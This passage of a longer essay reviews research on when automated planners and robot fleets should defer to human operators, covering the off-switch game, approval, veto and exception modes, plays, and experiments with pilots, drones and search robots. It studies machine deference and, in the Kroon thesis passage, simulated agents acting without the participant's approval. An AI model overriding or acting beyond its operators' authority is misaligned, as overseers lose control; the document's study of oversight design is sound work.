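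Their example of misplaced deference is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has good information about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so putting a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. Designers also sacrifice usefulness if they try to make a machine safe by having it doubt everything. In their simulations, machines with more uncertainty than the evidence warranted deferred more and were less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

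### Replies to the game

One reply, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017), relaxes the assumption that human errors follow the particular curve above. It describes deferring simply as letting the human decide, so the analysis can cover approving a new assignment as well as switching a machine off.

A more serious objection is that the person in the original game knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that when each side knows something the other doesn't, a machine that always defers can do worse than one that sometimes acts alone, even if the human is perfectly rational. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows which version the code for the job suits. All four combinations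 are equally likely.

| Payoff from running the code | Old-version code | New-version code |
|---|---|---|
| Computer on version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer on version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code she is approving. Her best reply is to say yes only when the computer runs version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking, since the worst outcome is a loss of 1, and asks only about new-version code, which could crash the computer. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could decide every case correctly and the average would be 2.

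For drone 4, a bare "accept or reject" prompt therefore wastes much of what the operator knows. The planner has the battery levels and flight times, and she knows about the camp. If the prompt shows her the planner's data, she can combine it with her own knowledge, but the prompt takes longer to read. If there isn't time, the planner might act alone on diversions that can't go badly wrong and send the rest to her for approval. Garber and colleagues also prove that when the human has more information, the best policy can defer to the human less often, so a better display doesn't automatically justify more requests.

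Freedman and Gleave (2022) found another weakness in the original results, which require that human feedback use no time or other resources. Retasking doesn't meet this condition, so the gain from asking has to be assessed with something like the stopping rule before it can settle whether to wait.

### What favours a human decision

Asking first is more valuable when a mistake can't be undone. In the example with even odds, a wrong diversion loses 20 points. Suppose the operator could recall drone 4 early enough to limit the loss to 5. Sending it at once and correcting mistakes afterwards would then gain 12.5 points on average, while asking first would gain 15 minus the points lost to delay. A 20-second wait at 0.5 points a second loses 10, so it would be better to send the drone at once, provided that the operator notices mistakes in time. If the battery allows only one trip over the ridge,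 a recall can't save the rest of the sector, and the argument for asking first applies again. Scerri and colleagues left the study of decisions that the user could reverse for future work.

The clearest reason to ask a person is that they know something the planner doesn't, because that knowledge produces the gain in the off-switch game. But the knowledge has to bear on the decision. An operator who knows the terrain well may still have nothing to add about which of two drones has more charge.

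The off-switch game is harder to apply to conflicts of value, because it assumes a single human whose choices reflect what she wants. Diverting drone 4 improves the chances of a hiker beyond the ridge and worsens those of a hiker in its sector. If one of the two is diabetic, some people would give that person priority and others would not. When the search commander, the police and the families disagree, the operator's answer reveals her own view, and it binds the others only because the organisation has given her the authority to decide.

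A person may need to make the decision for the sake of accountability, even if they decide no better than the planner. The law may require it, or the search team may want someone who can explain afterwards why half a sector went unsearched. Someone who approves a change without reviewing it is named on the record but can't explain the choice.

### Whether one scale can hold all of this

The stopping rule requires the gain from waiting and the loss from delay to be measured on one scale. One objection is that nobody can say how many points accountability is worth, or convert a hiker's survival and a commander's right to decide into the same units as battery charge. If the scale is arbitrary, the answer of 20 seconds is arbitrary too.

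Experience with the Fridays gives the objection some support. Users wanted to forbid certain actions outright, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime or acting without the user in the five minutes before a meeting. Scerri and colleagues let them, and ranked these prohibitions above expected value, so that no gain could outweigh one. They did this for the practical reason that users knew things they couldn't express as numbers, but the prohibitions also suit someone who thinks that the numbers don't exist. Basich and colleagues likewise allow hard limits on technical, legal or ethical grounds.

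Absolute limits have problems too. In the Friday system, a prohibition rules out any action with even a small chance of leading to the forbidden situation. That is tolerable for lunch meetings, but a drone in flight always has some chance of ending up where it shouldn't. Limits also leave most decisions open. When the developers combined all ten of their users' constraints, these removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations the software could plan for, and it still had to choose among a great many plans for the rest.

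So the objection is a good reason not to let a single score decide who has authority over every reassignment. It is a weaker reason to abandon the arithmetic, which can work without an exact value for the operator's decision. If the operator takes 20 seconds on average to respond and each second of delay loses 0.5 points, asking is worthwhile when the operator's decision is worth at least 10 points more than the planner's. A search commander may be able to judge whether the difference is more than 10 points, even if she couldn't give an exact figure.

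By the same arithmetic, if delay loses 2 points a second, the average request loses 40 points but improves the decision by only 20, so compulsory approval loses an average of 20 points per request. A commander might accept that loss when a diversion would leave a sector unsearched for the night, but not when it would take two minutes.

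## Approval, veto and standing permission

Whichever mode a fleet uses, the operator will sometimes fail to answer. She may be on the radio, studying another drone's video or outside the truck. The mode determines what drone 4 does in the meantime and which mistakes are easiest to make.

### Approval mode

In approval mode, the operator might see a line on the map from drone 4 to the heat signal, with accept and reject buttons. If she doesn't answer promptly, the proposal can go out of date. If she accepts after four minutes, drone 4 has less charge than when the planner made the proposal, and may be further from the ridge. The planner should therefore recalculate before acting on a late acceptance, and ask again if its recommendation has changed.

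Operators can also answer promptly without understanding what they are approving. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each scenario contained a different conflict, in which either the clearance set incompatible goals or the flight-deck automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots had the authority to refuse what the automation proposed, but they often let it go ahead because they didn't notice the conflict, especially under time pressure.

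The pilots were particularly bad at noticing conflicts in how the automation carried out a clearance, and were most likely to miss them when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system, combined with the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why extra actions are easy to miss. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check the readings they expect to change instead of scanning all the instruments. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the height restrictions for the descent, because these may no longer apply. A pilot who checks for the new runway will find it and have no particular reason to look for the missing restrictions. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened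 the page they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

The operator in the truck could make the same mistake. She might approve the diversion and confirm that drone 4 is heading for the ridge, without noticing that the planner has also taken the rest of drone 4's sector off the task list because no other drone had enough charge to finish it. The prompt should list that change beside the diversion.

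All the pilots in the experiment worked by consent, so it doesn't show whether approval mode is worse than the alternatives. A pilot who doesn't notice a conflict won't veto it either. But the results are a good reason not to treat an operator's approval as proof that she knew about the side effects.

A refusal gives the planner very little information. If the operator refuses to send drone 4 to a spot because of the forestry crew's camp, the planner may propose drone 5 for the same spot a few seconds later. She needs a way to say whether she objects to the drone, the destination or the timing.

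### Veto mode and the cost of silence

In veto mode, the operator sees the same proposal with a countdown. If she doesn't respond before it ends, the planner proceeds as if she had consented, even though she may still be reading, may not have seen the prompt, or may have lost the connection.

The effect of changing the default is easy to calculate if we ignore losses from delay. As before, a justified diversion gains 30 points, an unjustified one loses 20, and staying put scores 0. Suppose the operator reviews 60% of proposals in time and always judges those correctly.

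| Chance that the diversion is justified | Average score in approval mode | Average score in veto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 9 | 11 |
| 90% | 16.2 | 26.2 |

The two modes differ only in the 40% of cases she doesn't look at. These cases score zero in approval mode, but in veto mode they score what the planner would score alone, which is positive on average if more than 40% of its proposals are justified. So veto mode suits a planner whose unchecked decisions are better than leaving the fleet as it is.

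That assumes the operator looks just as often in both modes, which may not be true if the software can proceed without her answer. With even odds, veto mode loses its advantage if she looks at only 40% of proposals instead of 60%. At 90% odds, veto mode is better even if she never looks. But a good average can include rare disasters. If one proposal in a hundred would send a drone into a helicopter's path, the designer should exclude that kind of proposal from veto mode.

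A ten-second countdown may be enough for an operator who is waiting for the prompt but not for one in the middle of a radio call. A longer countdown delays good diversions as well as bad ones. When a recall would do little harm, drone 4 could set off at once and the operator could veto the diversion until it reaches the ridge. Drones 3 and 5 shouldn't begin taking over drone 4's sector before then.

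### Comparisons with several drones

*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared manual control, approval mode and management by exception, in which the software went ahead unless the operator intervened. Twelve people used each mode to supervise one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The software's advice was always correct for one group and correct 95% of the time for the other, and participants weren't told which group they were in. Approval mode had some clear performance advantages over both other modes, though its effects on workload and trust depended on the other conditions. With only twelve participants split into two groups, the study is limited evidence for choosing a mode.

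Later experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory complicate the result. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise a series run in a simulation where each task could be automated to a different degree. In the first experiment, people supervised one or three drones and planned routes with three levels of automation. They took longer when automation was high because they checked the imperfect planner's work. The checking may have been worthwhile, but it means fleet operators can't count on both faster decisions and careful checks.

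The next experiment came closer to retasking. As new requests for images arrived during the mission, participants divided them among the drones and then re-routed the drones to match. The experimenters automated each step either heavily or lightly. Participants completed both steps faster when the levels of automation were similar than when one was high and the other low. A follow-up with more demanding work found further evidence of *mode errors*, in which someone acts on a false belief about how the automation is set.

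Olson describes a fatal mode error. In January 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to program a shallow glide path. Because a different autopilot mode was active, the input commanded a descent at 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway. If a fleet requires approval for new tasks but offers only a veto on new routes, an operator might make a similar mistake and leave a route change unanswered, believing it won't take effect until she accepts it.

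In the follow-up, participants also seemed to become complacent at the higher level of automation. For instance, they missed a routing error after a series of correct routes. The planner's reliability mattered less at the lower level, where participants did more of the work themselves.

The laboratory also tried adjusting the level of automation during a mission, raising it when the operator's performance fell. People did better than with a fixed level. But in a study of 24 participants, those whose automation changed on a timer did about as well as those whose automation changed with their performance. The benefit may therefore have come from the change itself, perhaps because it kept people alert, rather than from getting help when they needed it.

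When participants could choose the level of automation for an image-analysis task, highly extraverted people chose the highest level, where they had to respond only to veto the software's recommendation, while less extraverted people chose a level that required their consent. If the same is true of fleet operators, two people working consecutive shifts might leave the same planner on opposite defaults. The second operator would need to know which default was in force before ignoring any prompts.

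These studies are weaker evidence about authority than they seem, because the highly automated settings generally did more of the work as well as needing fewer decisions from the operator. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the default from the effect of the extra help.

### Exception mode

In exception mode, the operator first learns of the diversion from a report, after drone 4 has left. The idea dates back to at least 1911, when Frederick Taylor, an American writer on industrial management, recommended that managers receive only short summaries in which an assistant had pointed out the especially good and especially bad exceptions. In a fleet, software picks out the exceptions.

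In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods examined a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes, with air traffic controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. No such system existed, so the researchers taught its rules to working controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers, then gave them imagined incidents to resolve together. The incidents across the series of studies included communication failures, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

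Dekker and Woods call the controllers' situation a double bind. Intervening early was appealing, but it was hard to justify because it reduced the traffic the airspace could handle, and hard to carry out because it added to their workload. If they waited, they had to take over a situation that might already be getting worse.

The operator has the same problem with drone 4. If she recalls it after ten seconds, before its camera has a clear view of the heat signal, she may be calling off a rescue. Two minutes later she has better evidence, but the drone is over the ridge with less charge, and neighbouring drones have started covering its sector, so recalling it would mean a second changeover.

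Software can alert the operator when something needs attention, but the designer has to choose the threshold in advance. Dekker and Woods found that alerts set this way typically come too early or too late. They distinguish an *anomaly*, which is something unexpected in the process, from an *exception*, which is a judgement that whoever is in charge isn't handling it well. A low battery on drone 4 is an anomaly. It becomes an exception if the planner has no workable plan for getting the drone home. A simple battery alarm would sound in both cases, and the operator would still have to find out which it was.

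She may also hesitate because she can't tell what the planner is already doing about a problem. A 1976 report on newly automated steel plants described supervisors who frequently left faults to escalate because they could see little of the process and didn't know whether stepping in would interfere with the machine's own corrections. An operator who sees drone 4 drifting off course might assume that the planner is steering around a tree. A display of the planner's next intended move would help her judge.

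Dekker and Woods add that effective supervisors look for trouble and check how others are managing it, rather than waiting for reports. That makes exception mode less attractive as a way to save attention, since the operator has to keep watching drones that may never need her. The evidence comes from simulated incidents in a system that nobody had built, so it identifies the difficulties better than it shows how often they would occur.

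### Plays

Standing permission lets a person make the decision in advance, at a less busy time. One way to give it is through a *play*, a term from team sports. A captain calls a play that everyone has practised, and the players work out the details on the field. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) applies this idea to machines, so that a supervisor can delegate a whole goal or specify parts of the plan.

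For the hiker search, a play called "check signal" might authorise the planner to send the nearest suitable drone, have it photograph the spot from two sides and return it to its sector. The operator can call the play with one command and add that drone 2 must stay where it is. By calling the play, she approves a type of diversion and does not have to approve each turn.

The best-known tests used RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of robots. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments. In the first, plays helped people win more often and finish sooner when they couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people did better when they could use both plays and manual control, though their workload was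 slightly higher. In the third, flexible interfaces were better with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight, possibly because choosing how to delegate is itself work.

Ruff and Calhoun describe a similar design for drones, called FLEX-IT, in which an operator can move between flying by hand and calling a play by voice. Nineteen drone operators gave it favourable ratings and comments. One of its intermediate controls lets the operator sketch a flight path for the near future, usually in less than a minute. This would take about 90% less of the operator's attention than flying the same paths by hand, but the time for flying by hand was hypothetical, and an operator would presumably still look at the drone now and then.

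In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues argue that predetermined plays may be too limiting for complex and uncertain missions. If no play exists for a heat signal beside a forestry camp, for example, the operator has to use the closest one or go back to manual control.

Standing permission can also last too long. It continues until someone revokes it, so a planner may still be sending drones over the ridge after fog arrives, under a rule that made sense at noon. A planner that may divert only one drone at a time could still do so twenty times in an hour, and the operator might never have agreed to that much disruption if she had seen it as a single proposal. With a time limit and a cap on the total number of diversions, the planner would need her approval again once it reached either limit.

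### One order for four robots

In a pilot study at the US Military Academy, Aldridge, Errico and colleagues tested a simpler kind of delegation (*Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, 2025). The 22 participants each moved four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation under two conditions. In one, they set a destination for each robot. In the other, they set one destination for the group, and the robots kept the formation themselves.

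The route crossed three lines on the map. At each line the participant radioed a superior and waited for permission to continue, so in the group condition the robots had freedom only within each stage. A search team could use the same arrangement: the planner could move drones freely within one valley, but a person would decide when to start on the next.

| Average result | Separate destinations | One destination for the group |
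|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 4.05 minutes | 4.32 minutes |
| Formation score, out of 12 | 9.45 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Workload rating | 14.2 | 12.5 |

The differences in formation and awareness were statistically significant. The perfect formation score isn't surprising, because the software kept the wedge without human help. Participants also did better on yes-or-no awareness questions, such as whether the robots could crash into each other, when they weren't placing each robot by hand. This result is more interesting, because delegating more might have been expected to make people less aware.

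Aldridge and colleagues had also expected group control to be faster and less demanding, but time and workload were very similar in both conditions. The two conditions used different planning software, so the interface may account for some of the differences. Nothing changed during the mission, and the robots moved in a straight line over flat ground, so the study didn't test what happens when a group order turns out to be wrong partway through.

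### Changing the planner's priorities

An operator can also change the planner's objectives rather than individual assignments. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested this with 30 people using OPS-USERS. In the simulation, two aircraft and a boat searched for targets, and a fourth vehicle carried weapons. The planner proposed schedules, and the operator could accept, reject or change them. Only the operator could identify targets and approve weapon launches.

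Clare compared three ways of setting the planner's goals: fixed priorities, a single goal chosen by the operator, and any combination of goals chosen by the operator and weighted equally. Participants rated their own performance and confidence highest when they could choose several goals. They also changed the settings less often, understood the situation better and had more spare mental capacity. Overall mission performance didn't differ significantly between adjustable and fixed priorities.

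Choosing a single goal gave better results on individual aims, such as finding new targets. But it led to some breaches of the rules of engagement, the military instructions on when force is allowed. In some cases operators destroyed a target without permission. The breaches happened even though the software couldn't launch a weapon without the operator's approval. Perhaps focusing the planner on one goal drew the operator's attention away from the others.

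If the operator in the hiker search told the planner to prioritize only the investigation of new signals, it might send a drone to every warm rock and leave the sectors uncovered. Each diversion would be a good decision by the priorities she had set. Minimum coverage should therefore be a fixed limit, separate from the priorities she can adjust, like the prohibitions that the Friday developers ranked above expected value.

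Adjustable priorities still have an advantage over plays, because operators can use them in situations for which nobody has written a play. Clare and colleagues cite earlier work in which operators thought about routes more in terms of overall goals and tactics than numerical optimisation. Choosing goals lets operators communicate some of that thinking to the planner.

### When the machine takes control

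In the cases so far, the person and the planner have agreed on who may decide, but a robot may also change tasks while someone is steering it. *Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) describes three degrees of authority over a shared resource such as the steering. With *access*, either side can use it but has to wait until the other has finished. With *pre-emption*, one side can take control from the other. With a *control guarantee*, the other side can't take control back. If both sides have only access, they have to cooperate, but if both can pre-empt, they can keep taking the steering from each other indefinitely.

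In the first experiment, 14 people searched for targets with a ground robot. Each participant had to take manual control to identify a target. While the participant was in control, the experimenters simulated a battery fault, and the robot started back to base. On the screen, the battery icon turned orange, the control mode blinked and switched from "manual" to "supervised", and a message announced the return to base.

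Ten of the 14 didn't understand what was happening and persisted with the target. Nine of those ten were still in conflict with the robot at 50 seconds, the longest duration in the results. Eye-tracking showed that three of the ten hadn't looked at any of the signs, and two others had looked at the new mode and the return message but not at the battery icon. All four who did understand had looked at the battery icon and at least one other sign. People apparently needed to see both that the robot was leaving and why.

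Researchers call this kind of fixation *attentional tunnelling*. Extra alarms may not help, because the person is already ignoring the ones on the screen. In a second experiment with 12 people, the software therefore removed the video that the operator was watching and replaced it for four seconds with a message saying that the battery had failed and the robot was returning. Ten people gave up control immediately. The other two understood the message but thought they had time to stay near the targets. (A later account, Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, gives slightly different counts, with 9 of 13 people fixated in the first experiment and 9 of 11 yielding at once in the second.)

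The difference is large for such small groups, and the message seems to have worked mainly by giving people the reason. But blanking the video screen for four seconds could be dangerous if the operator was using it to steer around a person. The method also assumes that the robot is right. The two people who held on had understood the fault and were making a deliberate judgement about the remaining charge, and a system that treated all resistance as fixation would have overruled them.

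Conflict between people and automation can be fatal when neither can yield. Olson describes the crash of an Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya in April 1994. The copilot accidentally engaged a mode for abandoning the landing, so the autopilot adjusted the trim to climb while the pilots used the elevators to keep descending. The pilots didn't realise what the autopilot was doing, and its design at the time didn't let them override it by pushing against the controls. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

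Retasking a drone that an operator is steering requires a clear rule about whether the operator or the planner has priority. The rule could require the planner to wait until the operator releases the drone before assigning it elsewhere. A battery emergency might justify overriding the operator, but the screen should then immediately show why this happened and what the drone will do next.

An unapproved action can also damage the working relationship. In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) had 30 participants lead a simulated search-and-rescue team with two artificial agents. One agent moved freely, and the participant directly controlled the other. About a third of the way through the mission, the agents began acting without the participant's approval. An agent then promised to do better. For one of the two groups of participants, it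 also reduced its level of automation and offered to let the participant restrict its cooperation with the other agent.

Kroon measured trust at three points and found no significant difference between the two repairs. With 30 people in two groups, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and since both groups received a promise, it can't show whether the promise itself helped. The participants' comments suggest that the team's communication and shared understanding also didn't match what they had expected. Restoring trust may be the wrong aim if the agents are likely to exceed their authority again. A leader who trusts them less might check them more closely, which would be reasonable after an unapproved diversion.

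## Whether operators improve the machine's reassignments

An operator who can refuse or change an assignment may correct the planner's mistakes or replace a good assignment with a worse one. Running similar missions with and without the operator's changes is the most direct way to find out which happens more often. A few researchers have done this, and their results varied with the robots' work.

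### Four vehicles and a replan button

The best-known test used OPS-USERS, the planning system in which vehicles bid for tasks. Cummings and colleagues had people supervise four simulated vehicles, three for searching and one armed, the same mix as in Clare's study of adjustable priorities. The mission was to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

The operator chose tasks for the vehicles to divide among themselves and answered messages from a command centre. If an area seemed to need more attention, she could add a search task there, and the vehicles would rearrange their work to include it.

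The system worked in approval mode, so the operator accepted or rejected each new plan. A replan prompt, a flashing green button with a sound, alerted the operator to a new plan. Clicking the button opened a screen that compared the current schedule with the proposed one, using shapes that filled with colour as a plan covered more ground and more tasks. Before deciding, the operator could drag in a task that the planner had left out and see the resulting schedule. If there wasn't enough time or fuel for the task, the system removed it again.

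The planner could produce a new plan about every 10 seconds, but the experimenters held plans back so that prompts came roughly every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. After about half an hour of training, 31 people each completed three ten-minute missions, one at each interval.

Only nine of the 31 operators consistently reviewed plans when prompted. The others ignored some or all of the prompts. Cummings and colleagues compared only the nine, whom they called collaborators, with a perfectly obedient operator. One person played this role for 27 missions, opening every new plan immediately, accepting it unchanged and never adding a search task.

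The collaborators changed about 30% of the plans. They found up to 50% more targets than the obedient operator, and at least 20% more at every prompt interval. They also covered up to 30% more area, but this advantage disappeared when prompts came every 120 seconds. Tracking did not measurably improve, and the number of hostile targets destroyed did not differ significantly.

The advantage in area disappeared because the obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground as prompts became less frequent. Vehicles searched when they had no other task and received new tasks only when the operator accepted a plan, so a longer gap between prompts probably left more time for searching. The collaborators still found more targets at that interval. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people were good at identifying unsearched areas and at judging which areas were worth searching again and when.

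The planner's short horizon helps explain why people improved the search. Each vehicle planned only four waypoints ahead to keep the calculation manageable, so it could follow a good local route and still leave a large area across the map unsearched. A person could easily see that area.

Tracking left much less room for improvement. The software estimated how quickly each target's position would become uncertain and scheduled return visits to match. It kept track of known targets 79% to 99% of the time. The armed drone followed fixed rules for destroying targets, shadowing each hostile one until it received the order to fire. A person had to make the decision to fire, but changing the drone's schedule didn't help.

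### How far the result reaches

The result from the nine collaborators is hard to apply to operators in general, because the researchers chose the nine after the experiment. They chose them for responding to prompts, which is better than choosing the nine highest scorers. But the nine also performed significantly better than the other 22, played more video games than average and had no military experience. They may have been better at this kind of work already, in which case making the other 22 answer every prompt wouldn't have raised them to the same level.

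The paper doesn't compare the other 22 with the obedient operator. If the nine found 30% more targets than that baseline and the other 22 found only about 12% fewer, the whole group would average no gain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some operators can improve on the planner, but it doesn't show whether adding a typical operator would.

Accepting every plan takes little skill, so using one person for the baseline is less of a problem. Using one person also kept response times steady, usually under half a second. But the 27 missions can't show how much the results would vary between people, even if they all accepted every plan.

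It is also unclear which of the collaborators' actions helped. They changed plans and could add search tasks, while the obedient operator did neither. The extra searches seem the more likely cause, because all the gains were in searching. If they account for the whole improvement, an operator who could suggest places to search but could not approve or reject plans might have done just as well. A third group that accepted every plan but could add searches would have tested this.

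### How often to ask

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, looked more closely at operators who didn't follow the prompts. They found that rapid replanning can overload operators and make the whole system perform worse. Those who ignored prompts and imposed their own rapid replans had more work and kept the vehicles from performing at their best. Operators who performed poorly also tended to have negative attitudes towards drones.

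In some cases, frequent replanning may be partly a result of a mission already going badly. An operator whose vehicles keep losing targets has good reason to ask for new plans more often.

The nine collaborators coped well with all three prompt rates. Their utilisation (the share of the session they spent on something other than watching) averaged 44%, and performance can fall sharply above 70%. Utilisation didn't differ significantly between the prompt rates. The researchers had selected these people for keeping up with the prompts, so the result doesn't show that other operators could manage a prompt every 30 seconds.

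In a follow-up study, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere and Clare (2010) started operators at one of three replan alert rates and let them change it. Most did, and they favoured particular intervals between alerts whichever rate they started with. The starting rate still affected how well the mission went, so designers can't assume that operators will make up for a badly chosen default.

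More frequent replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking. The best rate therefore depends on which matters more, and an operator who picks a comfortable rate may be setting that priority without realising it. Maere and Clare recommend letting operators adjust the rate, though they say its overall effect on missions needs more research.

### A team that preferred the robot's plan

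Human judgement is well suited to searching for hidden targets because nobody knows where they are, whereas in a factory the planner may have nearly all the information it needs. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) studied a small-scale imitation of factory work in which a participant, a robot and a human assistant fetched and assembled eight kits of Lego parts.

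The team had 16 jobs, eight fetching and eight building. The robot could only fetch. Two workers couldn't use the same fetching station at once, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. The researchers timed each participant on every job beforehand and gave the timings to the participant and the robot's scheduling software.

Each of the 24 participants worked under three arrangements. In one, they decided who did every job. In another, they chose only their own jobs and the robot allocated the rest. In the third, the robot allocated everything. The software decided the order of the jobs in all three.

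| Average time in seconds | Person allocates all jobs | Person chooses own jobs | Robot allocates all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the schedule | 315 | 108 | 30 |
| Doing the work | 582 | 564 | 520 |
| Total | 897 | 672 | 550 |

Compared with the participant's allocation, the robot's saved about a minute of work and nearly five minutes of planning. Participants made each kind of allocation only once, so they might have become faster with practice. But in a fleet that is already working, conditions could change again even if a new assignment took only two minutes to make.

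Participants in a study by Gombolay and colleagues said they were most likely to want to work with the robot again if it allocated all the jobs, though the researchers had expected people to like partial control best. One participant said that planning for three workers was "a headache". Another disagreed: "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Some suggested letting the robot assign the work and the person override it.

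People also gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot gave them. In a second experiment, a human took over the robot's role and secretly used the same scheduling software. Participants who chose their own jobs then took about 11% less work than the software would have given them. The human worked at the robot's pace, so speed can't explain the difference. Perhaps people were more willing to leave work to a human colleague than to a robot that could do the same jobs.

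This is weaker evidence about retasking than about planning a shift. The team allocated all the jobs before starting, so nobody had to abandon a half-built kit. Participants made their own allocations from scratch instead of reviewing the software's, and they had no private knowledge to add. They were volunteers recruited around a university, and workers who had to follow such schedules every day might object more.

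### Search robots with and without an operator

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) used real robots to test the value of an operator. An Australian team had built the system for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as helmets, ropes and mannequins representing survivors.

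Robinson and colleagues first reviewed four one-hour runs in caves. Operators had driven robots by remote control for less than nine minutes in total, mainly to send them to new areas, which led to two extra finds. Because the robots needed so little help, the researchers set up a comparison with missions in which they got none.

Two expert operators, each with around 100 previous runs, completed twelve half-hour missions at an outdoor test site in Brisbane. Three or four ground robots searched for 16 hidden objects in each mission. In half the missions, the operator could redirect the robots at any time. In the other half, the robots chose where to go, and the operator only confirmed what they had found.

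| Six missions of each kind | Operator could redirect robots | Robots chose for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Objects scored, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered, in square metres | 17,714 | 15,937 |
| Average time to first find | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait for the operator to review a find | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |

The operators helped most when the robots' own task list had a gap. On one course, the researchers added an obstacle that left only a narrow way through. A robot without help got past it but then stopped exploring in that direction, because the software hadn't generated a task on the other side. The operator said that driving the robot a little further would have restarted task generation. In a matched mission, an operator got the robots past the difficulty.

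The scores were similar in routine conditions. On the final pair of missions, the robots found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner without an operator directing them.

The difference of nine objects may overstate the value of redirecting robots, because operators in charge could also correct finds that the software had misidentified or put in the wrong place on the map. They weren't allowed to do this in the other missions. One operator said he scored at least one object by working out its position from the map, not by redirecting robots.

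The order of the missions may also have affected the results, because each operator directed the robots first and then watched them run the same course without intervening. Knowing the course by the second mission may have helped operators review finds faster. But steering robots also takes attention away from reviewing, and operators rated their workload higher when they could intervene. The difference in safety events is too small to mean much.

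In interviews, operators described both useful and harmful interventions. When time was running out, they could send a robot straight to an unexplored section, while the software might first have worked through every small gap nearby. They could also tell when a robot had finished with an open area, whereas the software, designed for tunnels, sometimes treated open outdoor space as a huge area still to explore.

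But one operator recalled that, in a cave run outside the experiment, taking manual control had made robots roll over and damaged them. In another mission, he expected the robots' chosen routes to leave them too little time to cover the course, but they covered it quickly. The other operator felt a stronger urge to intervene on a day when his mood was worse, though he noted that the course was also harder. After watching the robots work alone, the first operator advised leaving them be "unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene".

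### Knowing when to leave a robot alone

That advice assumes the operator can recognise a clear reason. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested whether this ability depends on experience. They used a simulator that ran the same autonomy software as the Subterranean Challenge robots and recruited 11 novices, 11 people with some relevant knowledge and 5 experienced users.

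Each participant watched a robot explore four tunnel maps, each designed with a point where the robot would get stuck or make a poor choice. Participants could intervene once per map by setting a waypoint for the robot to go to. The simulation then stopped. The researchers later ran it forward to see how much more area the robot would cover, and compared this with what it covered when left alone.

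Novices intervened earlier than the other groups, usually in response to obvious signs such as a robot stopping beside a wall. More experienced users gave the robot longer to recover. One of them thought he had still intervened too soon on one map, because the robot seemed about to correct itself.

After experienced or intermediate users intervened, the robot covered significantly more ground than it did alone. Novices' interventions produced no significant improvement, and some made things worse. On one map, novices and intermediate users sent the robot into a narrow tunnel without recognising that it would have trouble there.

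Confidence was a poor guide to which operators would improve the reassignments. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7 out of 10, experienced users 6.8 and intermediate users about 4.2. Giving more authority to the most confident operators could easily favor the wrong people.

On the third map, the robot made good progress until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. A human could have helped a lot at that point, but only a few participants noticed the mistake, since the robot was still moving and didn't look stuck. The robot covered more ground on this map without human help than with it.

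Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. This could work when a robot is stuck and can detect that it isn't moving. It wouldn't have helped on the third map unless the software could also recognise that it had chosen a poor tunnel.

The study had only five experienced users, and the analysis appears to count each person's four interventions as independent results, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. The limit of one intervention also kept users from making further changes. A novice who sent a real robot into a narrow tunnel could see the problem and redirect it, or make things worse with several more changes.

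### Helping with a task or taking the robot away

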